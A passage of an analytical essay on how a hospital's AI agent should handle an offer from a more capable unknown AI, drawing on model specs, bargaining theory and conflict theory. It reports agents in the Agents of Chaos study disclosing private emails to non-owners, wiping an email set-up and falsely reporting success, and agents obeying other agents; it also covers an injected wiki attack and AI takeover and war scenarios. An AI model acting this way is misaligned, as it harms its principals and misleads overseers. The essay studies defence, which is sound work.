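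Bostrom then argues that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. Prudentially, the host might treat us better or worse depending on what we do. Morally, the norms might be part of what morality is, or ordinary courtesy might require us to respect them, as a guest follows the rules of a house. Or, if there are moral truths to discover, beings that far surpass us in nearly every other field of knowledge are probably better at discovering them. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", one that is cooperative and respects the host's norms.

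A norm is hard to follow if nobody knows what it requires. Bostrom acknowledges that, without direct communication, our own moral thinking may be our only guide to the host's views. A superintelligence might infer more, but it may not be able to establish by reasoning alone whether the host exists. People who try to work out what these norms might be tend to arrive at general principles, such as keeping accurate beliefs, preventing extreme suffering and avoiding irreversible steps. Most hospitals already agree with these principles, and none of them requires an AI to obey a stronger one. Knowing what is right also doesn't guarantee doing it, and Bostrom notes that a superintelligence may need moral motivations of its own before it complies with norms for moral reasons.

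The argument gives the hospital's agent very little reason to obey the stranger. An AI can be much more capable than a scheduling agent without being a member of the cosmic host, and it could easily claim to speak for the host even if it didn't. Bostrom's point about moral knowledge also concerns the average or typical member of a vast population, and the agent has met only one AI.

If anything, Bostrom's examples of courtesy favour the hospital. The stranger is a visitor in the hospital's systems, so the hospital sets the house rules. In another example, a traveller shares a sleeping compartment with passengers who want the window open. The traveller may have a moral reason to respect their wish even if strong enough to overrule them, and the stranger is in the same position with the hospital.

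### Authority comes from the principals

A visiting surgeon may know more than anyone on a hospital's staff and still have no right to order an operation. The staff should listen, but the hospital gives authority to people it can instruct, hold responsible and dismiss. An agent's principals have authority over it for similar reasons, since they are responsible for what it does and can correct it. An unknown AI, like the visiting surgeon, may be worth listening to, but it has no authority over the agent because it is not accountable to those principals.

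If ability conferred authority, any AI could take over weaker agents by showing that it was better at their jobs. A hostile AI could do this as easily as a helpful one, and every agent would be loyal only until it met a more capable system. Even if following the best available adviser would give the hospital the good results it wants, an agent that decides to do so unasked takes a power that nobody gave it. The hospital can make that choice itself, for instance by telling its agent to follow the software supplier's instructions.

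AI developers have written similar principles into their rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers, who build applications on the model, and then instructions from users. Web pages, program outputs and quoted text have no authority, and the model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. It also should not let such text change how it interprets the higher-ranked rules, whether the text contains an order, a logical argument or a warning that thousands will die.

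Even delegated authority has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added steps to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and ask the user to confirm. The hospital's agent has even more reason to ask, because nobody has told it to follow the stranger.

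A weakness of this ranking is that a message's authority depends on how it arrives. If the stranger writes through the hospital's public booking chat, the software may pass its words to the model as a user's message, with a user's authority. The hospital's own instructions would still rank higher, just as a car dealer's bot in another of OpenAI's examples refuses a user who orders it to sell a car for $1. But within those instructions, the agent would have to give the stranger the same service as any patient. The hospital should therefore set limits that hold for every user, and have its software mark messages from unidentified AIs as untrusted text.

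OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation, which would include most encounters with an unknown AI. The order of authority stayed much the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

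In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec and called the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk. The model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, and it should report signs that someone has compromised human oversight. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. An agent that may not replace its principals' decisions with its own judgement can hardly replace them with a stranger's. One change loosens the spec, since users can now override the rule on controlling side effects.

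Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight when its aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. An AI that took orders from an unknown AI would remove itself from its principals' control.

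An AI model may not follow its written rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI put overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from safety to tone, so they don't show how often a model obeys someone it shouldn't.

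### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues looked for such failures over two weeks in February 2026. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, access to the chat service Discord, and permission to run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Most also had email accounts. An owner controlled each agent's set-up. Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents and tried to make them fail, often as "non-owners" with no authority over them.

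The agents carried out most non-owner requests that didn't look openly harmful. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and disclosed emails, even when the request had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner. One agent became suspicious when a non-owner asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner. It refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

In one case, a researcher's message to an agent called Ash went missing because of a technical error. The researcher rejected every solution Ash offered and accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologized. The researcher then said time was short and asked for a list of all recent emails to search. Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash handed over the contents of nine unrelated emails.

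Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email. When the non-owner asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis supplied it, including that number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis had apparently recognised that the first request was suspicious, but not that the second would reveal the same information.

Obedience can also damage the owner's property without achieving what the non-owner wanted. Ash had promised to keep a researcher's secret, and the researcher pressed Ash to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it asked for confirmation, wiped its whole local email set-up and reported success. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the email software.

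Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures could happen, not to measure how often they do. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The non-owners in these cases were people, so applying the results to a far more capable AI is an inference. But the researchers needed only a plausible request, some urgency and an apology to exploit, and an AI could use the same tactics. Agents also sometimes follow other agents, as some did in July 2026 when others appointed themselves coordinators.

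Shapira and colleagues also judged that their agents could complete well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand a problem to their owner. An agent needs that ability when a stranger makes it an offer, so the hospital should specify in advance which requests must go to a person.

### Using advice without obeying it

An agent that refuses everything an unknown AI suggests will waste good advice. If the unknown AI is right about the fault, patients miss more appointments with each hour the agent refuses, and they gain nothing from its strictness about who may give it orders.

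But the agent can often use advice without obeying the adviser. Suppose the stranger says that a clock change moved some appointments by an hour. The agent can look up those appointments, reproduce the error in a test copy of the software and give the explanation to the hospital's staff, who can write the fix themselves. The hospital then benefits from the stranger finding the cause, which was the hard part, without granting it any access. This works whenever checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with the mathematical proofs discussed earlier.

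Urgent warnings can work the same way. If the stranger reports that two operations are about to start in the same theatre, the agent can check the schedule and move one if it already has permission. It would be acting on the schedule and its principals' instructions, and it would have done the same if a patient had pointed out the clash.

Other advice is much harder to check. The agent can't verify a forecast that a supplier will fail next year, and it may not be able to review a complete replacement for the booking software in time to be useful. True advice can also mislead, since a hostile stranger could report one fault and leave out another that it plans to exploit. But if the stranger is helpful, caution in these cases loses value, because the hospital earns 6 units less by raising the alarm and waiting than by deferring. With a 70% chance that the stranger is helpful, that is an expected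 loss of 4.2 units.

### What deferring is worth to the hospital

With the payoffs in the hospital's table, the expected value of deferring is

0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−1000) = 7 − 2.5 − 50 = −45.5

Nearly all of the loss comes from the 5% chance that the stranger is hostile. If the ratio of helpful to trading strangers stays the same, deferring is better than ignoring the stranger only when the chance of hostility is below about 0.47%.

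The result also depends on how much harm a hostile stranger could do with what it receives. At a 5% chance of hostility, deferring would break even if the worst loss were 90 units instead of 1,000. Following a small, reversible suggestion, such as restarting one program, can be reasonable when the agent already has permission to do it. But small steps add up. Ash went from looking for one missing message to handing over nine unrelated emails, through requests that each went a little further than the last. The agent should therefore judge each request by everything the stranger would have if the agent agreed.

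## Negotiating from a weak position

An agent that negotiates instead of deferring still makes its own decision. The hospital's agent can reject the stranger's terms, propose others, or walk away and leave the booking fault unfixed. Bargaining theory helps estimate how much that freedom is worth against a much stronger party. It also shows that a weaker party can willingly accept a deal and still end up worse off than if the two had never met.

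### How two sides divide a gain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out how two rational people would share the benefit of cooperating. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, rather than modelling the haggling. The two should not settle for one deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen should not change the outcome, nor should measuring one side's satisfaction in different units. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal (their disagreement points).

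In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. With the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. If they could also pay each other, they would make equal profits.

Suppose a weak side and a strong side have 100 units to divide. Without a deal, the weak side would have 10 and the strong side 50, so a deal creates 40 extra units. If the weak side gets *x*, the product of the gains is (*x* − 10)(50 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 30. Each side then gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra 40 units.

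Nash assumed that the two sides bargain equally well, that each fully knows the other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other without its consent. The hospital's agent can't count on any of this. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) allows for unequal bargaining power by giving one side's gain more weight in the product. A weight of 90% is equivalent to nine identical players bargaining against one. With that weight, the strong side takes 36 of the 40 extra units and the weak side gets the other 4, which brings its total to 14.

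Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining theory to situations where threats can play a role. If the strong side can do damage, the weak side's disagreement point is what it would have left after the damage. Suppose the strong side could reduce that from 10 units to 0 at no loss to itself. A deal would then create 50 units more than the two sides would have without one, and the weak side would get a tenth of these, or 5 units.

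| Situation | Weak side's disagreement point | Strong side's weight | Weak side gets | Strong side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 10 | 50% | 30 | 70 |
| Unequal power | 10 | 90% | 14 | 86 |
| Unequal power and a threat | 0 | 90% | 5 | 95 |

In the last row, the weak side gets half of what it would have had if the two had never met. Accepting is still rational, because refusing would leave it with nothing. This result depends on the difference in power as well as the threat. With equal power and the same threat, the same side would get 25.

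When the strong side's bargaining weight is 90%, each unit added to what the weak side would get without a deal (its disagreement point) raises its share by 0.9 units, whereas each unit added to the total being divided raises it by only 0.1. A weak bargainer should therefore spend more effort on its alternatives than on making the deal bigger. For example, before discussing terms with the stranger, the agent should find out whether the hospital's software supplier could fix half of the fault next week.

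### What patience does

Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's proposal. In one version, both players would rather have a slice now than the same slice later, and a *discount factor* measures how much. A slice delayed by one round keeps 99% of its value for a player with a factor of 0.99, and 80% for a player with a factor of 0.8.

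Suppose the strong side has a factor of 0.99 and the weak side 0.8. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let *x* be the strong side's share when it proposes, and *y* the weak side's share when it proposes. Then

1 − *x* = 0.8*y* and 1 − *y* = 0.99*x*

which gives

*x* = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.96

If the strong side proposes first, it takes about 96% of the pie, and the weak side immediately accepts the remaining 4%. Proposing first would raise the weak side's share only to about 5%. If both sides had a discount factor of 0.99, the first to propose would get just over half.

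Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount for each round of bargaining. If the player who moves first loses less per round than the other, it takes the whole pie, even when the difference is tiny.

Patience is therefore one source of bargaining power in Kalai's version. When the rounds are very short, the two theories agree, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 give the more patient side a weight of about 96%. The hospital loses appointments every day the fault continues, while an AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once may lose almost nothing by waiting. A temporary workaround, such as taking bookings by telephone, would make the hospital more patient and improve its disagreement point.

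### Where a weak side's leverage comes from

These theories take each side's strength as given. Mohseni, whose result about hidden capability appeared earlier, asks where the weaker side's strength comes from and whether it lasts. Mohseni's subject is humans and AI, and in particular the hope that the two will stay on good terms because they need each other, whatever the AI's goals are. The argument against this hope has four premises:

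1. The relationship benefits both sides only as long as humans are better off than they were before AI. This is a definition.
2. Humans are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. Mohseni proves this within a model.
3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage. Mohseni assumes this and gives reasons for it.
4. AI systems keep caring enough only as long as something reliably penalises the ones that don't. Mohseni proves this for a population in which systems that keep more resources spread faster.

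If the premises are true, a good relationship with very capable AI depends on its care for humans, and that care depends on reliable penalties.

In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI uses its share to pursue its own goal. If humans get enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI is fully productive. Otherwise it achieves a fraction *θ* of its full productivity. Mohseni calls *θ* the AI's independence. At 0, the AI can produce nothing without human help, and at 1 it doesn't need any.

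Let *m* be the share that keeps humans working and *h* the share that makes them as well off as before AI. If the AI doesn't care about humans at all, a deal that benefits both sides exists only when

*θ* < 1 − max(*m*, *h*)

Without human cooperation, the AI loses a fraction 1 − *θ* of its output, so it will never give up more than that fraction of the resources to keep humans cooperating. For example, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need a fifth of them to be as well off as before. If a tenth is enough to keep them working, both sides can gain as long as the AI's independence, *θ*, is below 0.8, because the AI can then give humans more than a fifth and still come out ahead. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because an AI that produces twice as much per unit of resources does so with or without human help.

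Humans can also have leverage through the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Suppose the AI's independence is 0.9, so human cooperation is worth only a tenth of its output. If humans could also make it lose 15% of its full output in a conflict, it would give up as much as a quarter of the resources to avoid that conflict, and humans would get the fifth they need. But the AI would do better if there were no humans, so Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as mutually beneficial. This kind of leverage shrinks as the AI grows. If the AI's output rises tenfold and the damage humans can do stays the same, the loss falls from 15% of its output to 1.5%.

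Being needed doesn't guarantee a good deal, either. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give humans only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have after a conflict, whichever is more. In the example, that could be a tenth of the resources, which is half of what humans need to be as well off as before. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement point.

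Once the AI neither needs humans nor has anything to fear from them, only its care for them can keep them above their old standard of living. Mohseni measures care by the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal. In the example, to keep humans above that standard, an AI that could produce 1 unit of output from all the resources would need a weight of at least 0.24, rising to 0.76 at 10 units and 0.97 at 100. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two sides' welfare. The rise towards 1 also depends on assuming that the AI's goal is insatiable, so that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans.

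Caring about humans also puts an AI at a disadvantage against AIs that keep everything. Suppose caring systems give 20% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take 30% of what those hold. On average, the uncaring systems lose 15%, less than the 20% the caring ones give away, so the uncaring systems spread.

Much of the argument depends on the premise about lost leverage, which could be false. New tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI might never stop needing them. Very unequal partnerships also last in nature, such as the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni replies that such partnerships survive because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do what they did, and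 the number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, they lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI with open-ended goals could make them worse off without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Barnett's argument is stronger for an AI that wants little, or that wants things humans don't use. It is less reassuring for the hospital, because an AI that needed nothing from it would have little reason to ask for access.

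### When the weaker side is an AI

Mohseni's results need some changes before they apply to the hospital's agent. The stranger wants access, so the hospital has something to withhold. But if access to any hospital would do, the stranger can ask hundreds of other agents, and the hospital is like one of several identical suppliers. It has more leverage if the stranger wants something that only this hospital has, such as its patients' records, but granting access would also be most dangerous in that case.

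The agent has less power to impose losses than the humans in the model, who can halt an AI's development or fight it. The agent can close the connection and report the unknown AI. How much either action would matter to that AI depends on whether people act on the report.

If the stranger can run copies of the agent's model, it could also bargain with them thousands of times and learn the worst terms they tend to accept. The hospital can limit what the stranger learns by giving its agent private instructions about which terms to refuse, because copies without those instructions would reveal the model's general habits but not the hospital's limits.

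In other ways, the agent's position is better. Humans in Mohseni's model can't return to a world without AI, but the hospital can often go back to how things were before the stranger's message, with only a faulty booking system, as long as the stranger can't harm it without the agent's help. The agent also bargains on someone else's behalf, and if the hospital's software prevents it from opening patient records, it can't hand them over, however much the stranger pressures or persuades it.

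### Why an offer can be bad news

Bargaining becomes harder when one side knows more about what they are trading. The economist George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In one of his examples, used cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, with all values equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of 1, the owners of cars worth more than 1 won't sell, so the cars on offer are worth an average of 0.5 to their owners and 0.75 to a buyer. Buyers would lose money on average, and the same is true at every other price. Nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

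In the hospital's case, the side asking for access is better informed. Suppose that the hospital's loss from granting access is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The stranger has studied the software and knows the exact loss, and access is worth 1.5 times that loss to it. The agent estimates an average loss of 50, so a repair worth 60 looks like a good trade. But the stranger will offer 60 only if access is worth more than 60 to it, which means that the hospital would lose more than 40. The average loss in those cases is 70, so accepting leaves the hospital 10 units worse off on average. The hospital would need a repair worth more than 75 to gain on average.

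Before proposing terms, the agent should consider what it would learn if the stranger accepted them. If a much better-informed party accepts the agent's first demand immediately, the agent probably asked for too little or misunderstood what it was giving up.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose rational people with the same initial beliefs have made every trade worth making, and some of them then learn something in private. The new information can't lead to a trade that everyone knows is acceptable to all of them. Each person would realise that the others were willing to trade only because of what they had learned, and would refuse.

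Their theorem doesn't rule out a deal for the hospital, because the fault is real and the stranger may be able to repair it easily. But it suggests checking whether the stranger could gain from the deal without harming the hospital. A company that sells repairs obviously could, because it gets paid. If an unknown AI offers valuable work in exchange for access to a booking system and has no apparent use for that access, that is some evidence against the offer, though a weak agent may fail to think of a legitimate reason that a more capable system has.

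### Experiments with unequal negotiators

Researchers have tested negotiations between unequal models, although the gaps were far smaller than the one between the agent and the stranger. In Anthropic's office market, Haiku, the weaker model, paid most when it bought from Opus, the stronger one. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Those averages cover different items, but the same person's agent also bought the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, so a weaker model probably can't make up the difference by sounding tough.

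*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models in negotiations over real cars, homes and electronic devices. The researchers gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller the wholesale price and only the buyer the budget. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree. The researchers compared the deals that DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, made with three weaker models to those it made with another copy of itself. The weaker models paid 1–2% more than the copy when buying and received 7–14% less when selling. The hospital's agent is in effect selling access, and selling was the worse role for a weak model in this experiment.

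Some buyers lost money simply by revealing their budget. They were instructed to share it only if necessary, but many disclosed it when the seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then based their price on that figure, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covers 9,840 negotiations, most of them between newer models. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer was told whether demand was high or low. GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got 41.9% of the gains from trade against a copy of itself but 35.2% against GPT-5.2. As a seller, its share fell from 58.1% to 47.7%. Part of GPT-5.2's advantage came from holding out. Negotiations between the two models lasted 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller.

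Liang and Xu also told each agent how patient both sides were. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split, and the models' capability for only 8%. The more patient side gained, as Rubinstein's theory predicts, but the splits were less extreme than in the theory. When the seller was much more patient, the theory predicted about 13% of the gains for the buyer, but buyers got 40%. Current models tend to pull deals towards an even split, which helps the weaker side. The hospital can't rely on a far more capable AI to do the same.

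These experiments set an agent's patience with a number in the prompt, so a company can choose how patiently its agent bargains, however much delay harms the company. The hospital could tell its agent to bargain as if nothing were urgent. This would work less well against an unknown AI that can see the missed appointments.

When models from different companies negotiated, capability didn't predict which one would win. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the gains when it sold to flagships from OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% when it sold to its two rivals. An AI's bargaining style may therefore be a greater threat to a weak negotiator than its general ability, at least among models this close in capability.

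Weak models also accepted contracts that would lose them money, despite instructions to reject them. One side did so in 19.2% of the negotiations between the least capable models, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the flagships. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models. The hospital could similarly use software outside the agent to block any deal below a minimum the hospital has set. This would protect against bad arithmetic, but not against terms whose risks nobody has put a monetary value on.

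Conceding quickly is no safer than conceding gradually. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, each of which knew its own price limit but not the other side's. Models that opened with an ambitious offer, conceded gradually and waited got the largest share of the gains and completed the most deals. Buyers that gave way quickly got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals. The models also sometimes accepted losses or failed to walk away when no price could benefit both sides.

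A negotiator has to recognise its own strength to know when to walk away, and models have been poor at this. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some models a good alternative and plenty of time, and others a poor alternative and a deadline. The models conceded more in the strong position than in the weak one. An agent with this habit might refuse a reasonable offer when the hospital urgently needs the repair, and concede too much when the staff already have a fix.

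*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes an experiment in which information was less of an advantage than theory would suggest. Giving the seller information about the buyer's preferences increased the buyer's payoff by about 0.07 and slightly reduced the seller's. The models understood what the other side wanted but often used that knowledge to accommodate the other side. An unknown AI with the same habit might be a generous partner even if it knew far more than the hospital's agent. But developers can train such habits away, and the agent cannot check whether the unknown AI's developers did.

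### What negotiating is worth to the hospital

In nearly all these experiments, the worst result was a bad price or no deal. The hospital also has to consider a stranger that wants access in order to do harm. With the payoffs in its table, the expected value of negotiating for limited, revocable access is

0.70 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.05 × (−200) = 4.2 + 0.75 − 10 = −5.05

This is much better than the −45.5 from deferring, but it is still a loss. Helpful and trading strangers together add 4.95, and the 5% chance of a hostile stranger more than cancels that gain. If the ratio of helpful to trading strangers stays the same, negotiating breaks even when the chance of hostility is about 2.5%.

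The request for access may be evidence that the stranger is hostile. If hostile strangers ask for access twice as often as others, and the agent's 5% estimate didn't already account for this, the chance of hostility rises to about 9.5% and the expected value of negotiating falls to about −14.3.

Better bargaining wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the agent got the full 10 units from a helpful stranger and doubled its gain from a trader to 6, the expected value would still be −1.5, because the hostile case would be just as bad. A hostile stranger may not care what terms it agrees to, since it might never honor them. Demanding better terms could make matters worse by driving away honest traders and leaving hostile strangers.

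The agent should therefore bargain mainly over how much access it gives. It could offer one hour's access to a test copy of the booking software with no patient records, and let staff install the repair. Suppose these limits reduced the gain from a helpful stranger to 4 and from a trader to 2, but cut the loss from a hostile one to 50. The expected value would be 2.8 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.8, a small gain. The hospital's own systems would have to enforce the limits, because the stranger might not keep a promise to respect them.

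## Why a stronger party's promises are hard to rely on

The hospital can enforce an access limit with its own software, but many other terms would depend on what the stranger does after it has got what it wanted. The stranger might promise to delete any patient records it sees, or to leave the booking system alone after the repair. The agent then faces the same commitment problem as Alice, the investor who left her money in the bank because she expected the company to keep it all.

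### Why rational sides fail to agree

Political scientists have studied this problem mainly as a cause of war. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some way of dividing it should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One obstacle is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and can gain by misrepresenting it. The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has any secrets.

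Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the victim of the first betrayal won't be alive to punish it.

Fearon's account of preventive war is closer to the encounter. One side is growing stronger, and both know it. The declining side would accept today's terms if they would last, but the rising side will demand more once it can, and no promise it makes now will stop it. The declining side may therefore attack while it still has a chance, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint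 in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth making because a stronger Russia would obviously have broken it. Fearon doesn't think this alone caused the war.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the hospital and the stranger have 100 units at stake in each of two periods, and whoever wins a conflict takes everything left. With human help, the hospital has a 0.7 probability of stopping the stranger now, but would lose 20 units by trying. By the next period the stranger will be stronger, so the hospital's probability of stopping it will be only 0.1, and trying would lose 10 units.

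Acting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the weaker side. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 today. Next period, resisting would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so a self-interested stranger can offer 0 and the weaker side gains nothing by refusing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100.

The table assumes that conflict costs the stranger nothing beyond what it may lose.

| Outcome | Weaker side | Stranger |
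|---|---|---|
| The weaker side acts now | 120 | 60 |
| Peace, with 100 for the weaker side today and 0 next period | 100 | 100 |
| Peace, with 100 for the weaker side today and 30 next period | 130 | 70 |

Both sides prefer the last row to a conflict. But when the next period comes, the stranger will do better by keeping the 30, and the weaker side can foresee this. The stranger also loses by being unable to commit to its promise, since it expects 60 from a conflict and could have had 70.

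*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found a condition under which bargaining breaks down in several problems of this kind: one side's power grows by more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the stranger can expect 60 by fighting today and 90 by fighting next period for what is left. That rise of 30 is more than the 20 that peace would save, which is what the weaker side would lose by acting now.

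The result depends heavily on how fast the weaker side's chances fall. If it still had a 0.3 chance of stopping the stranger next period, resisting then would be worth 20, and the stranger would have to offer at least that much. Waiting could therefore be worth 120, the same as acting now. Waiting is also at least as good as acting now if the chance of success today is 0.6 or less. A side that never had much chance of stopping the stranger loses little by waiting, so the commitment problem is most serious for one that is still strong but soon won't be.

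It also matters that the winner takes everything. If winning today gave no control over the next period, acting would be worth only 50. The stranger also cannot hand over any of the next period's units today. If it could hand over 20, no later promise would be necessary. Who sets the terms next period matters less, because even if the weaker side set them, the stranger could get 90 by fighting and so would concede at most 10.

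The example also assumes that the stranger will take whatever it can. If there were a 20% chance that it would give the weaker side all 100 units next period without pressure, waiting could be as good as acting. The example shows why the hospital's agent should not count on a promise from an AI it believes to be self-interested. It does not justify attacking every powerful AI, since some may be helpful, and the agent puts that chance at 70% for this stranger.

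Even if the stranger doesn't improve, the deal itself may make it more powerful. Fearon describes a similar case in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war that neither wanted. Access to a booking system could likewise put the stranger in a better position to demand access to everything else.

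### Why Goldstein expects more failures between humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that bargaining failures are unusually likely between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects 64% of the original total from fighting, and no division can give both that much. The odds are hard to judge because benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory and humans and AI have never fought a war, and people may also be overconfident.

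Goldstein also expects large and sudden power shifts. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and they may speed up their own development. Negotiations would likely cover whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans can switch it off, and concessions on either would also shift power. Even a compromise that allows a little self-improvement would shift power slightly.

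Finally, the two sides may lack shared conventions for limiting a conflict. Human armies have sometimes stopped at a coastline or refrained from using nuclear weapons because both sides recognised these as natural limits. An AI may have no territory, cities or civilians, so the two sides would have fewer such limits in common.

Goldstein's evidence comes from theory and the history of wars between humans, so it can't show how often deals with AI would fail. The argument about power shifts applies well to the hospital, since granting access could shift power. The point about conventions is also useful, because a rule such as "no patient records" lets the agent see clearly when the stranger has gone too far, whereas "reasonable access" leaves room for argument after every step.

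However, Goldstein sets aside systems that are dramatically stronger than humans. People who step on anthills don't bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing in the conflict. If the unknown AI is that far ahead, the theory of why deals fail barely applies to it.

### Repeated dealing

A promise is easier to believe from someone who wants to do business again. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a sale in which each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both cheat. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single sale, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

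Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* of another sale after each one, and that each side stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. An honest side expects a total of 3/(1 − *q*). A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in each later sale, for a total of 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Honesty pays at least as well when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *q*) + *q*

so the chance of continuing must be at least 0.5.

A capability gap can raise that threshold a lot. If a stranger could gain 21 units from one betrayal instead of 5, the chance of another sale would have to be at least 0.9. Betrayals may also be hard to notice. If the agent notices only one in ten, the original threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. And if the stranger could take 3 units from every later sale whether or not the hospital cooperated, the hospital's refusal would not punish it, and it would never gain more by being honest, however likely another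 sale was.

The stranger may also be the only one that knows when it will stop dealing with the hospital, so it could cheat on the last deal, or cheat and then return under a new name. Repeated dealing works best when each deal is small enough for the hospital to survive a betrayal and the stranger keeps needing something from the hospital that it can't just take.

### Staged exchange and escrow

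Breaking an exchange into small steps reduces what either side can gain by cheating on any one step. If the two sides split 100 units of work into 20 equal steps, and each side does its part of a step before the next begins, neither can lose much more than 5 units at a time.

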